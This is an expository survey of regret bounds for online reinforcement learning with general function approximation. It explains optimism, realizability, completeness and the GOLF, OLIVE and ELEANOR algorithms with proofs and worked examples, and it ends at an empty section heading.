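# Regret bounds for online reinforcement learning with general function approximation: confidence sets and their intractability

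## Episodic reinforcement learning, regret and function classes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act from the consequences of their actions. In the online setting, the agent starts with no data and must collect its own by acting in an unknown environment. The reward it misses while learning is called regret, defined as the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policies the agent uses. When the environment has few states, theorists know almost exactly how small regret can be. Most environments of interest have far too many states to list, so the agent must apply what it learns in one state to others it has never visited. It does this by choosing its predictions from a fixed class of functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape. This is called function approximation, and it is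 "general" when the theory assumes no particular form for the functions.

Much of the theory of online reinforcement learning with general function approximation studies algorithms that keep a confidence set, which contains every function in the class that fits the data well enough. The algorithm acts on the function in this set that predicts the most reward. Under suitable assumptions, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode approaches zero. But for general classes, nobody knows how to find that function in reasonable time, and much of the research looks for ways to avoid the search.

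### The episodic Markov decision process

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. We write $S$ and $A$ for the number of states and actions. Each step $h$ has a reward function $r_h(s,a)$ and a transition distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, neither of which the agent knows in advance. Every episode starts in the same state $s_1$ and ends after step $H$. At step $h$ the agent observes $s_h$, chooses an action $a_h$ and receives $r_h(s_h,a_h)$, and the environment draws the next state from $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

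A policy $\pi$ consists of $H$ rules, one per step, each mapping states to actions. Its value function gives the reward the agent can still expect from state $s$ at step $h$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'})\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed: take $a$ now, follow $\pi$ afterwards. Some policy $\pi^\star$ is best from every state at once. Its value functions, $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

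$$Q_h^{\star}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}^{\star}(s',a')\Big],\qquad Q_{H+1}^{\star}=0.$$

Anyone who knows the MDP can solve this equation backwards from the last step. $Q_H^\star$ is the reward at step $H$, and each earlier $Q_h^\star$ follows from $Q_{h+1}^\star$, which takes about $HS^2A$ operations in total. The best action in a state is the one with the largest $Q^\star$. The right-hand side of the equation defines the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_h$, so that $Q_h^\star=\mathcal{T}_hQ_{h+1}^\star$. For any candidate $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$, the difference $f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ is its Bellman error at step $h$. If this error is zero for every step, state and action, then $f=Q^\star$.

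### Regret and sample complexity

Let $\pi^k$ be the policy the agent plays in episode $k$. Its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_1^{\star}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)\Big).$$

An agent that never improves has the same regret in every episode, so its total regret grows in proportion to $K$. Sublinear regret, such as regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, means that the average regret per episode tends to zero.

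The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of episodes it needs to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Unlike regret, it does not count the losses incurred during learning. Such a guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

A low-regret algorithm yields a near-optimal policy with almost no extra work. After running the algorithm for $K$ episodes, we choose one episode uniformly at random and output its policy. The expected shortfall of this policy is $\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K$, the average of the $K$ shortfalls. By Markov's inequality, its shortfall is at most $3\,\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K$ with probability at least 2/3. If regret is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, the policy is therefore $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least 2/3 once $K\ge 9C^2/\varepsilon^2$.

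Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, give both this conversion and its converse, though the converse yields a weaker guarantee. Suppose an algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the total reward in each episode is at most 1. The agent can run the algorithm and then play the resulting policy for the remaining episodes, with regret at most about $C/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon K$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ makes this roughly $2C^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, well above $\sqrt{K}$ when $K$ is large, so a $\sqrt{K}$ regret bound is the stronger result. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill with "uniform-PAC" bounds, which avoid this loss. These bounds limit the number of episodes that are more than $\varepsilon$ suboptimal, for all $\varepsilon$ simultaneously,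 and directly imply a high-probability regret bound.

### The combination lock and the case for optimism

Occasionally acting at random is the simplest way to explore, but it can fail badly in an MDP. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the classical example of a combination lock. In a lock with $H=20$ and two actions in each state, one action moves the agent one place along a chain and the other ends its chances for that episode. The agent does not know which action is correct, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it takes twenty correct actions in a row. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

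Adding a learning rule to random play does not help by itself. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of $Q^\star$ for every state and action. In its usual $\varepsilon$-greedy form, it takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. If all estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first success, because earlier episodes give no reward. For a close variant of the lock, in which the agent must get the first $H/2$ actions right, Jin and colleagues show that the first success takes on the order of $A^{H/2}$ episodes. They trace the construction back at least to Koenig and Simmons in 1993.

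Yet the lock is easy for an agent that remembers which actions failed. Suppose the agent knows that the transitions are deterministic and that a wrong action ends the episode, and it assumes that every untried action earns the full reward of 1. It follows the known part of the chain and then tries a new action. If that action fails, it takes the other one in the next episode. Each failure rules out one of the twenty wrong actions, so the agent opens the lock by episode 21.

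This is the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty: where the data leave room for doubt, assume the best that they allow, and act on it. Say the agent's estimate $\bar V_1(s_1)$ of the best achievable reward is too high or exactly right, never too low, and it plays the policy $\pi$ that the estimate recommends. Then

$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;\bar V_1(s_1)-V_1^{\pi}(s_1).$$

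The right-hand side no longer involves the unknown optimal policy. It compares the agent's optimistic value estimate with the value its own policy achieves. If the two are close, the episode adds little regret. If they are far apart, the agent has just visited states where its estimate was wrong, and the data it collected there will lower the estimate. A regret proof along these lines consists mostly of bounding how many such corrections can occur.

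An agent may never correct a guess that is too low, because it stops trying that option. In another example from Foster and Rakhlin, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. It tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the better average. The better option gives 0 on its only trial with probability 1/4, in which case the agent never tries it again and its regret grows by an average of 1/4 per round.

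### The reward scale and the limits of tables

Regret bounds depend on how large rewards can be, and the literature has two conventions. Foster and Rakhlin let the total reward of an episode be at most 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward of each step be at most 1, so an episode can pay up to $H$. The same result looks different on the two scales. Here is how the best possible rates for an agent that keeps a separate entry for every state and action (the "tabular" case) compare, leaving out constants and logarithms:

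| | Total reward at most 1 | Each step's reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | $1$ | $H$ |
| Regret of an agent that earns nothing, at most | $K$ | $HK$ |
| Optimal tabular regret, for $K\ge SAH$ | $\sqrt{SAHK}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ |
| Episodes to an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

A bound for total reward at most 1 (left column) can always be converted to one for per-step rewards (right column) by dividing every reward by $H$, running the algorithm, and multiplying the regret by $H$. The reverse conversion can fail when rewards are sparse. The combination lock gives its whole reward at a single step, and multiplying that reward by 20 breaks the per-step limit, so a bound proved for per-step rewards may not shrink by $H$. In the tabular case the rates do agree after rescaling, since Foster and Rakhlin give $\sqrt{HSAK}$ as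 optimal for total reward at most 1. Every bound below is stated with its reward scale, and $K$ always counts episodes, because $T$ means episodes in Foster and Rakhlin but steps, $T=KH$, in the Q-learning paper. Assuming the same transitions at every step also reduces the tabular rate by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation achieves the tabular rate in the table for every $K$. This rate matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms achieved it only when $K$ was large. UCBVI, the first to do so, needed more than about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is $8\times10^{13}$ for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps.

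For images or text, even the optimal tabular rate gives no useful guarantee. With total reward at most 1, $\sqrt{SAHK}$ falls below the trivial bound $K$ only when $K$ exceeds $SAH$. Black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible states. With two actions and twenty steps, the bound is no better than the trivial one until about $5\times10^{31}$ episodes have passed. A tabular algorithm learns about a state by counting visits to it, but almost no picture appears twice. The lower bound matches the rate, so no algorithm can avoid this problem without an assumption about how states resemble one another.

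### Realizability, completeness and covering numbers

The assumption takes the form of a function class. For value functions, this is a product $\mathcal{F}=\mathcal{F}_1\times\dots\times\mathcal{F}_H$, where $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the candidates for $Q_h^\star$. Results from supervised learning motivate this approach. If a finite class contains the true regression function, least squares on $n$ independent examples has an expected squared error of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, regardless of the number of possible inputs. For a class of a billion functions, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is only about 21.

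Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true object. For a value class, this means $Q_h^\star\in\mathcal{F}_h$ for every $h$. One can also assume that a class of models contains the true MDP, or that a class of policies contains an optimal one. A realizable model class yields a realizable value class (compute $Q^\star$ for each model), and a realizable value class yields a realizable policy class (act greedily on each candidate), but neither converse holds. Realizability is enough for supervised learning but not for reinforcement learning, as the lower bounds that accompany the complexity measures will show.

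The agent never observes $Q^\star$, so it cannot fit $Q^\star$ directly. Instead, it can take a candidate $f_{h+1}$ for the next step and fit the targets $r_h+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$. Given the current state and action, these targets have mean $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$, which a fit within $\mathcal{F}_h$ can recover only if $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains it. Completeness is the assumption that $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}\in\mathcal{F}_h$ for every $f_{h+1}\in\mathcal{F}_{h+1}$.

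A class can be realizable without being complete, as a two-step example shows. At step 1, action $a$ leads to state $u$ and action $b$ leads to state $v$, both with reward 0. At step 2, every action gives reward 1 in $u$ and 0 in $v$. So $Q_2^\star$ is 1 at $u$ and 0 at $v$, and $Q_1^\star$ is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ contain only $Q_1^\star$, and let $\mathcal{F}_2$ contain $Q_2^\star$ and a wrong candidate $g$ with the two values swapped. The class is realizable. But $\mathcal{T}_1g$ is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ has no such function, so the class is not complete. An agent that fits targets built from $g$ can only return $Q_1^\star$, which differs from those targets by 1 at both actions.

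The class was complete without $g$. Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the class at the previous step must also contain the Bellman backup of each new function. In the example, adding $\mathcal{T}_1g$ to $\mathcal{F}_1$ restores completeness. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) allows a more flexible repair, using a second class $\mathcal{G}$ only for the fits and requiring it to contain $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ for every candidate $f$.

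Completeness in its basic form is the stronger assumption and implies realizability. The function after the last step is zero, so $\mathcal{F}_H$ must contain $\mathcal{T}_H0=Q_H^\star$. Then $\mathcal{F}_{H-1}$ must contain $\mathcal{T}_{H-1}Q_H^\star=Q_{H-1}^\star$, and so on back to step 1. This argument fails with a separate class $\mathcal{G}$, so one must also assume realizability. Both assumptions remain standard, and *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) starts from them. Steier remarks that one can rarely check completeness because it depends on the unknown transitions.

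Most useful classes are infinite, so the logarithm of a covering number takes the place of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. The $\epsilon$-covering number $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{F}}(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions in $\mathcal{F}$ such that every member of the class is within $\epsilon$ of one of them at every step, state and action. For the functions $f(x)=\theta x$ with $\theta$ and $x$ between 0 and 1, fifty evenly spaced values of $\theta$ cover the class to within 0.01. With $d$ such parameters, and nonnegative features that sum to at most 1, $50^d$ functions suffice, and $\log 50^d \approx 3.9d$. In general, the log covering number of a linear class at one step is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class, the covering number is at most $|\mathcal{F}|$.

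### Few episodes or little computation

With these definitions, a regret bound need not depend on the number of states. Assuming total reward per episode is at most 1, Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm GOLF has regret of order $H\sqrt{dK\log\mathcal{N}}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number of $\mathcal{F}\cup\mathcal{G}$, and $d$ measures how hard exploration is with the function class. The bound counts episodes, not computation. GOLF begins each episode by optimising over the confidence set, and they remark that no efficient method solves this problem in general.

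An algorithm is statistically efficient if the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in quantities such as $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the log covering number, and computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in the same quantities. Since every episode takes some time to play, an algorithm with a short running time cannot use many episodes. But an algorithm that uses few episodes can still have a long running time, because the number of episodes can depend on the logarithm of the class's size, while searching the class one function at a time takes time proportional to the size itself. For example, a class with one function for each setting of 100 on-off switches has $2^{100}$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is only about 69. A computer that checked a billion functions per second would need about $4\times10^{13}$ years to go through them all.

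In the tabular case, low regret and efficient computation hardly conflict. The 2018 Q-learning paper replaces random exploration with optimistic estimates and obtains regret of order $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ when each step's reward is at most 1. This is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above the optimum, but the algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of steps played, while UCBVI uses about $S^2A$ operations per step. Both algorithms run in polynomial time.

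With general function classes, whether an algorithm runs fast depends on what it has to compute. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) notes that regression over a finite class can always be solved by trying every function, but that some classes, including linear functions, have a fast method. For example, least squares with 100 linear parameters requires solving a system of 100 equations. Many papers therefore settle for oracle-efficiency, which means that the running time is polynomial if each call to a routine such as regression counts as one step. A fast routine for finding the best fit does not automatically give a fast way to find the most optimistic function in a confidence set.

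## Value-based methods: a confidence set built by regression

A value-based method learns $Q^\star$ directly, without first estimating the transition probabilities. GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), introduced by Jin and colleagues, does this with least-squares regression. The fitting is local because GOLF runs a separate regression for each step of the episode. It then picks the candidate value function with the highest predicted return from the start state, which makes the optimism global.

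### The GOLF algorithm

GOLF takes as input the candidate class $\mathcal{F}$, the auxiliary class $\mathcal{G}$, the number of episodes $K$ and a radius $\beta$. It starts with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}_h$ for each step $h$ and the confidence set $\mathcal{B}^0 = \mathcal{F}$. Episode $k$ then goes as follows.

1. Find the function $f^k$ in $\mathcal{B}^{k-1}$ with the highest predicted return, $\max_a f_1(s_1,a)$.
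2. Play its greedy policy $\pi^k$, which at each step takes the action with the largest $f_h^k(s_h,a)$.
3. Add the observed $(s_h,a_h,r_h,s_{h+1})$ to $\mathcal{D}_h$ for every $h$.
4. Recompute the confidence set as

$$\mathcal{B}^k=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\;L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta\;\text{ for all }h\Big\},$$

where

$$L_h(g,f_{h+1})=\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal{D}_h}\Big(g(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)^2.$$

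The quantity inside the square is the temporal-difference error, which is the prediction at one step minus the sum of the reward and the prediction at the next step. The regression targets depend on $f_{h+1}$, so each candidate $f$ has its own regression problem. GOLF finds how well the best function in $\mathcal{G}_h$ fits those targets, and keeps $f$ only if $f_h$ fits them almost as well at every step. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method that GOLF extends, would set $f_h$ to the best fit. GOLF also accepts slightly worse fits, which leaves a set of functions to choose from optimistically in the next episode.

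### Why GOLF subtracts the best fit

A simpler rule would keep every candidate whose loss $L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})$ is small. This rule fails when transitions are random. Fix a state and action, and let $y=r+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$ be the target. Its mean is $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}(s,a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_h(s,a)-y)^2\big]=\big(f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}\big)^2(s,a)+\mathrm{Var}\Big(\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big).$$

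The first term is the squared Bellman error, the quantity GOLF needs. The second is the variance of the next state's value, which differs between candidates. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this variance does not become negligible even when $f$ is close to $Q^\star$.

The variance can give the true function a larger loss than a wrong candidate. Suppose the start state has one action, which gives no reward and leads to state $u$ or state $v$ with equal probability. The second step gives reward 1 in $u$ and 0 in $v$. The true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 at $u$ and 0 at $v$. A wrong candidate has 0.5 at the start, 0.75 at $u$ and 0.25 at $v$. The true function predicts 0.5 at the first step, but its targets are 1 or 0, so it incurs a squared loss of 0.25 there in every episode and none at the second step. The wrong candidate is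 off by 0.25 at both steps and incurs $0.0625+0.0625=0.125$ per episode. Its total loss is half that of the true function, and the difference grows with the number of episodes.

Subtracting the best fit's loss corrects this. At the first step, the best fit to the true function's targets is their average $\bar y$, which is close to 0.5. After $n$ episodes, the true function's excess loss is $n(\bar y-0.5)^2$, which has mean 0.25 for every $n$. The wrong candidate's excess loss at the second step grows by 0.0625 per episode, so with $\beta=2$ GOLF rejects it after 33 episodes.

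The correction relies on completeness. Without completeness, even the best fit in $\mathcal{G}_h$ may be poor, so a candidate with a large Bellman error can pass the test.

An agent could also remove the variance by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, using them to estimate the variance, and subtracting it. *Risk Bounds* traces this idea to Baird (1995). In ordinary online learning, however, the agent sees only one next state per visit, and in a large environment it rarely returns to the same state. A simulator that can restart from a visited state removes this obstacle. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SimGolf, a variant of GOLF that uses such a simulator to estimate $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ directly and so does not need completeness.

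### An example with three candidates

With a horizon of one step, there is no next state, so the targets are the rewards. Suppose there are two actions with mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, and three candidates: $f^{(1)}=(0.5,0.7)$, which is correct, $f^{(2)}=(0.5,0.9)$ and $f^{(3)}=(0.8,0.7)$. Let $\beta=2$, and suppose each action always gives exactly its mean reward.

| Episodes | Most optimistic candidate | Predicted reward | Action played | Squared error per episode | Regret |
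|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 51 | $f^{(2)}$ | 0.9 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 52 to 74 | $f^{(3)}$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| 75 onwards | $f^{(1)}$ | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GOLF starts with $f^{(2)}$, which overestimates action 2. After 50 pulls the excess loss of $f^{(2)}$ is exactly 2, and the 51st pull takes it over the limit, so GOLF rejects $f^{(2)}$. These pulls add no regret, because action 2 is the better action. They also give no evidence against $f^{(3)}$, because its value for action 2 is correct. GOLF now plays action 1, which has the higher value under $f^{(3)}$, and loses 0.2 per episode until it rejects $f^{(3)}$ after 23 pulls. Only the true function is left, so the regret stays at 4.6.

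With $\beta=1$, GOLF would reject $f^{(3)}$ after 12 pulls, and the regret would be only 2.4. But real rewards are noisy, and a smaller radius makes GOLF more likely to reject the true function.

The example also suggests why regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$. If a candidate overestimates the reward of its chosen action by $\epsilon$, GOLF plays that action for about $\beta/\epsilon^2$ episodes before rejecting the candidate. Each episode adds at most $\epsilon$ regret, so the total is at most about $\beta/\epsilon$. Smaller errors can therefore cause more total regret, until $K$ episodes are too few to detect them. That happens at $\epsilon=\sqrt{\beta/K}$, where the total regret is about $\sqrt{\beta K}$.

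### The regret proof

The general proof has three steps. The first shows that $Q^\star$ stays in the confidence set. Take any rival $g\in\mathcal{G}_h$ and compare it with $Q_h^\star$ on the targets that $Q^\star$ generates, $y_t=r_t+\max_{a'}Q^\star_{h+1}(s_t',a')$. In episode $t$ the rival's loss exceeds that of $Q_h^\star$ by

$$W_t=\big(g(s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2-\big(Q_h^\star(s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2.$$

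The Bellman equation implies that $y_t$ has mean $Q_h^\star(s_t,a_t)$, so $W_t$ has mean $(g-Q_h^\star)^2(s_t,a_t)$. This mean is never negative, so $g$ can fit the data better than $Q_h^\star$ only by chance.

To limit the luck, Jin and colleagues show that the variance of $W_t$ is at most 36 times its mean. They then apply Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for data collected in sequence that becomes tighter when the variance is small. Write $M$ for the sum of the means of the $W_t$, and $\iota=\log(\mathcal{N}KH/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number of $\mathcal{F}\cup\mathcal{G}$ at scale $1/K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

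$$\sum_tW_t\;\ge\;M-C\sqrt{M\iota}-C\iota\;\ge\;-C'\iota$$

for some constants $C$ and $C'$. The second inequality holds because $M-C\sqrt{M\iota}$ is never less than $-C^2\iota/4$. The logarithm arises because the bound must hold for every function in the cover, every step and every episode at once. If $\beta$ is a large enough multiple of $\iota$, then $Q^\star$ is in every $\mathcal{B}^k$. This step needs realizability but not completeness. An inequality that ignored the variance would require a radius of order $\sqrt{K}$, and the final regret bound would grow like $K^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

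The second step bounds regret by Bellman errors. Since $Q^\star$ is in the set, the optimistic choice never predicts too low a return, so the regret of episode $k$ is at most the predicted return minus the actual one. This difference is a sum of Bellman errors:

$$\max_af_1^k(s_1,a)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\Big[\big(f_h^k-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k\big)(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

This holds because $\pi^k$ is greedy for $f^k$, so the expected value of $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k(s_h,a_h)$ under $\pi^k$ equals that of $r_h+f_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})$. In the sum over $h$, each $f_{h+1}^k$ then cancels against the next term, leaving the prediction at the start minus the expected total reward. In the three-candidate example, this bound gives $51\times0.2+23\times0.3=17.1$, while the actual regret is 4.6.

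In the third step, completeness lets us turn a small excess loss into a small Bellman error. Because $f^k$ is in $\mathcal{B}^{k-1}$, its loss on the earlier data is at most $\beta$ above that of the best function in $\mathcal{G}_h$. Since $\mathcal{G}_h$ contains $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k$, the loss of $f_h^k$ is also at most $\beta$ above the loss of $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k$. The mean of that difference in each past episode is the squared Bellman error, because the variance cancels. Freedman's inequality then gives, for a constant $C$,

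$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}\Big[\big(f_h^k-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k\big)^2(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le C\beta.$$

The second step involves the errors of $f^k$ under its own policy $\pi^k$, while the third bounds its errors under the earlier policies. A candidate may fit all past data and still be badly wrong in the states its own policy visits. A counting lemma closes the gap by limiting how often this can happen in terms of $d$, the Bellman eluder dimension. For each step $h$, the errors under the policies played add up to at most order $\sqrt{dK\beta}$ over $K$ episodes. Adding up the $H$ steps gives

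$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le C H\sqrt{dK\beta},\qquad\beta=c\log\frac{\mathcal{N}KH}{\delta},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, when the total reward per episode is at most 1.

Suppose both constants are 1, $H=10$, $d=20$, $\delta=0.05$, and the class contains a million functions. At $K=10^6$, the radius is about 33 and the average regret per episode is at most 0.26. At $K=10^8$, the average regret is at most 0.027. Below about 60,000 episodes, the bound exceeds 1 per episode and guarantees nothing. The size of the class matters much less than the number of episodes. Increasing it from a million to a billion functions raises the bound at $K=10^6$ by only 10%.

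### OLIVE and average Bellman errors

An older algorithm does without completeness. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, introduced OLIVE, or "Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination". It tests candidates by their average Bellman error under a policy $\pi$,

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\Big].$$

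OLIVE does not square the error, so the randomness of the next state averages out and one next state per visit gives an unbiased estimate. The same data can be used to estimate every candidate's average error. $Q^\star$ has an average error of zero under every policy, so OLIVE keeps it given enough data, and realizability is the only assumption needed about the contents of the class.

In each phase, OLIVE picks the most optimistic surviving candidate and plays its greedy policy for a batch of episodes to estimate the candidate's average error at each step. By the identity from the GOLF proof, these errors add up to the predicted return minus the actual return. If the sum is small, OLIVE stops and returns the policy, which must be near-optimal because the predicted return was at least as high as the best achievable return. Otherwise, some step has a large error. OLIVE then plays the same policy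 for a second batch, estimates every candidate's average error at that step, and permanently discards the candidates whose estimates are far from zero.

Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. A candidate that is 0.3 too high in half of the visited states and 0.3 too low in the other half passes the test, though its mean squared error is 0.09. This does no harm when the candidate is the one that OLIVE is playing, since only its total prediction has to be right. But a candidate can pass the test and still have a bad policy, as Jiang and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and a candidate predicts 0 for both. If it breaks ties in favour of the first action, its prediction is always right but its policy always gets a reward of 0. OLIVE selects $Q^\star$ over this candidate because it is optimistic and $Q^\star$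 predicts a reward of 1.

The number of phases depends on what Jiang and colleagues call the Bellman rank. For each step, the average errors form a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per candidate's policy. The Bellman rank $M$ bounds the rank of these matrices. If we ignore noise, each elimination adds a linear equation in $M$ dimensions that all survivors must satisfy. When a later survivor's own policy reveals a large error at the same step, the survivor satisfies all the earlier equations but violates the new one, so the new equation does not follow from them. There can be at most $M$ such equations per step, so OLIVE eliminates candidates at most $MH$ times.

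With total reward at most 1, the original version of OLIVE needs about $M^2H^3A\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a class of $N$ functions. The factor $A$ comes from taking a random action at the tested step, which lets OLIVE evaluate each candidate on its own greedy action. Jin and colleagues analyse a version that follows the chosen policy throughout and needs about $H^3d^2\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. GOLF needs about $H^2d\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$, fewer by a factor of $Hd$, which is 200 for $H=10$ and $d=20$.

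OLIVE's guarantee is also weaker than GOLF's. The target accuracy $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance, and during each elimination OLIVE keeps playing a policy that has already failed its test. Jin and colleagues list the lack of a sublinear regret bound among its disadvantages. Converting its sample complexity bound into a regret bound gives only the slower $K^{2/3}$ rate. *$\sqrt{n}$-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (2019) obtains the $\sqrt{K}$ rate for problems of low Bellman rank with a different algorithm. Dropping completeness doesn't make the computation easier either, because OLIVE as written goes through the whole class, and making its optimistic choice is NP-hard in the worst case.

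### ELEANOR and linear functions

For linear candidates, $f_h(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ with $d$ known features, GOLF's confidence set has a simple shape. Once we fix the next step's parameter $\theta_{h+1}$, least squares has a single best fit $\hat\theta_h$. The excess loss of any other parameter is exactly

$$(\theta_h-\hat\theta_h)^\top\Sigma_h(\theta_h-\hat\theta_h),$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the sum of $\phi_h\phi_h^\top$ over past data. Keeping the excess below $\beta$ therefore means keeping $\theta_h$ inside an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta_h$. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the agent has a lot of data and wide in the others.

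*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) built the algorithm ELEANOR on such ellipsoids, with a small regularisation term added to $\Sigma_h$. In each episode, ELEANOR chooses $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H$ together to maximise the predicted return from the start state, with each $\theta_h$ in the ellipsoid that $\theta_{h+1}$ determines. GOLF later generalised ELEANOR to arbitrary function classes.

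ELEANOR keeps every candidate linear because it assumes only linear Bellman completeness, under which the backup of a linear function is linear. Adding a bonus to the estimated value of each state and action, working backwards from the last step, would be easier, but a linear function plus a bonus is generally not linear. The assumption then doesn't cover its backup, and the fitting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Because its candidates stay linear, ELEANOR guarantees optimism only at the start state, which is all the regret proof needs, and its estimates at later states may be too low.

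If values are at most 1 and every step has $d$ features, ELEANOR has regret of order $Hd\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for $K$ above about $(Hd)^2$. For linear classes, the dimension and log covering number in GOLF's bound are both about $d$, so the bound gives the same rate. In linear MDPs, where bonuses do work, ELEANOR improves on the earlier bonus-based bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ because it avoids bonuses, which enlarge the set of value functions that the confidence bound has to cover.

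Their analysis also covers approximate completeness. The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal{I}$ is the largest gap, at any state and action, between the backup of a linear function and its best linear approximation. It adds a term of order $H\sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$ to the regret. With $H=10$, $d=20$, $\mathcal{I}=0.01$ and a constant of 1, this is 0.45 per episode out of a possible 1, and more data does not reduce it because the term is linear in $K$. The lower bound contains the same term, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

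But $\mathcal{I}$ is large if the fit is bad at even a single state, including one that no policy visits. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) extends GOLF's guarantee to a weaker form of approximate completeness, in which the auxiliary class only has to approximate each backup in mean square over the states and actions that the candidates' greedy policies visit.

With a single step, ELEANOR reduces to LinUCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among actions with linear rewards. The highest reward predicted by any parameter in the ellipsoid is then $\phi^\top\hat\theta+\sqrt{\beta}\,\|\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is quick to compute. With more steps, changing $\theta_{h+1}$ moves the centre of the ellipsoid for $\theta_h$, so the agent cannot optimise one step at a time. Zanette and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists.

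### Other losses and robust objectives

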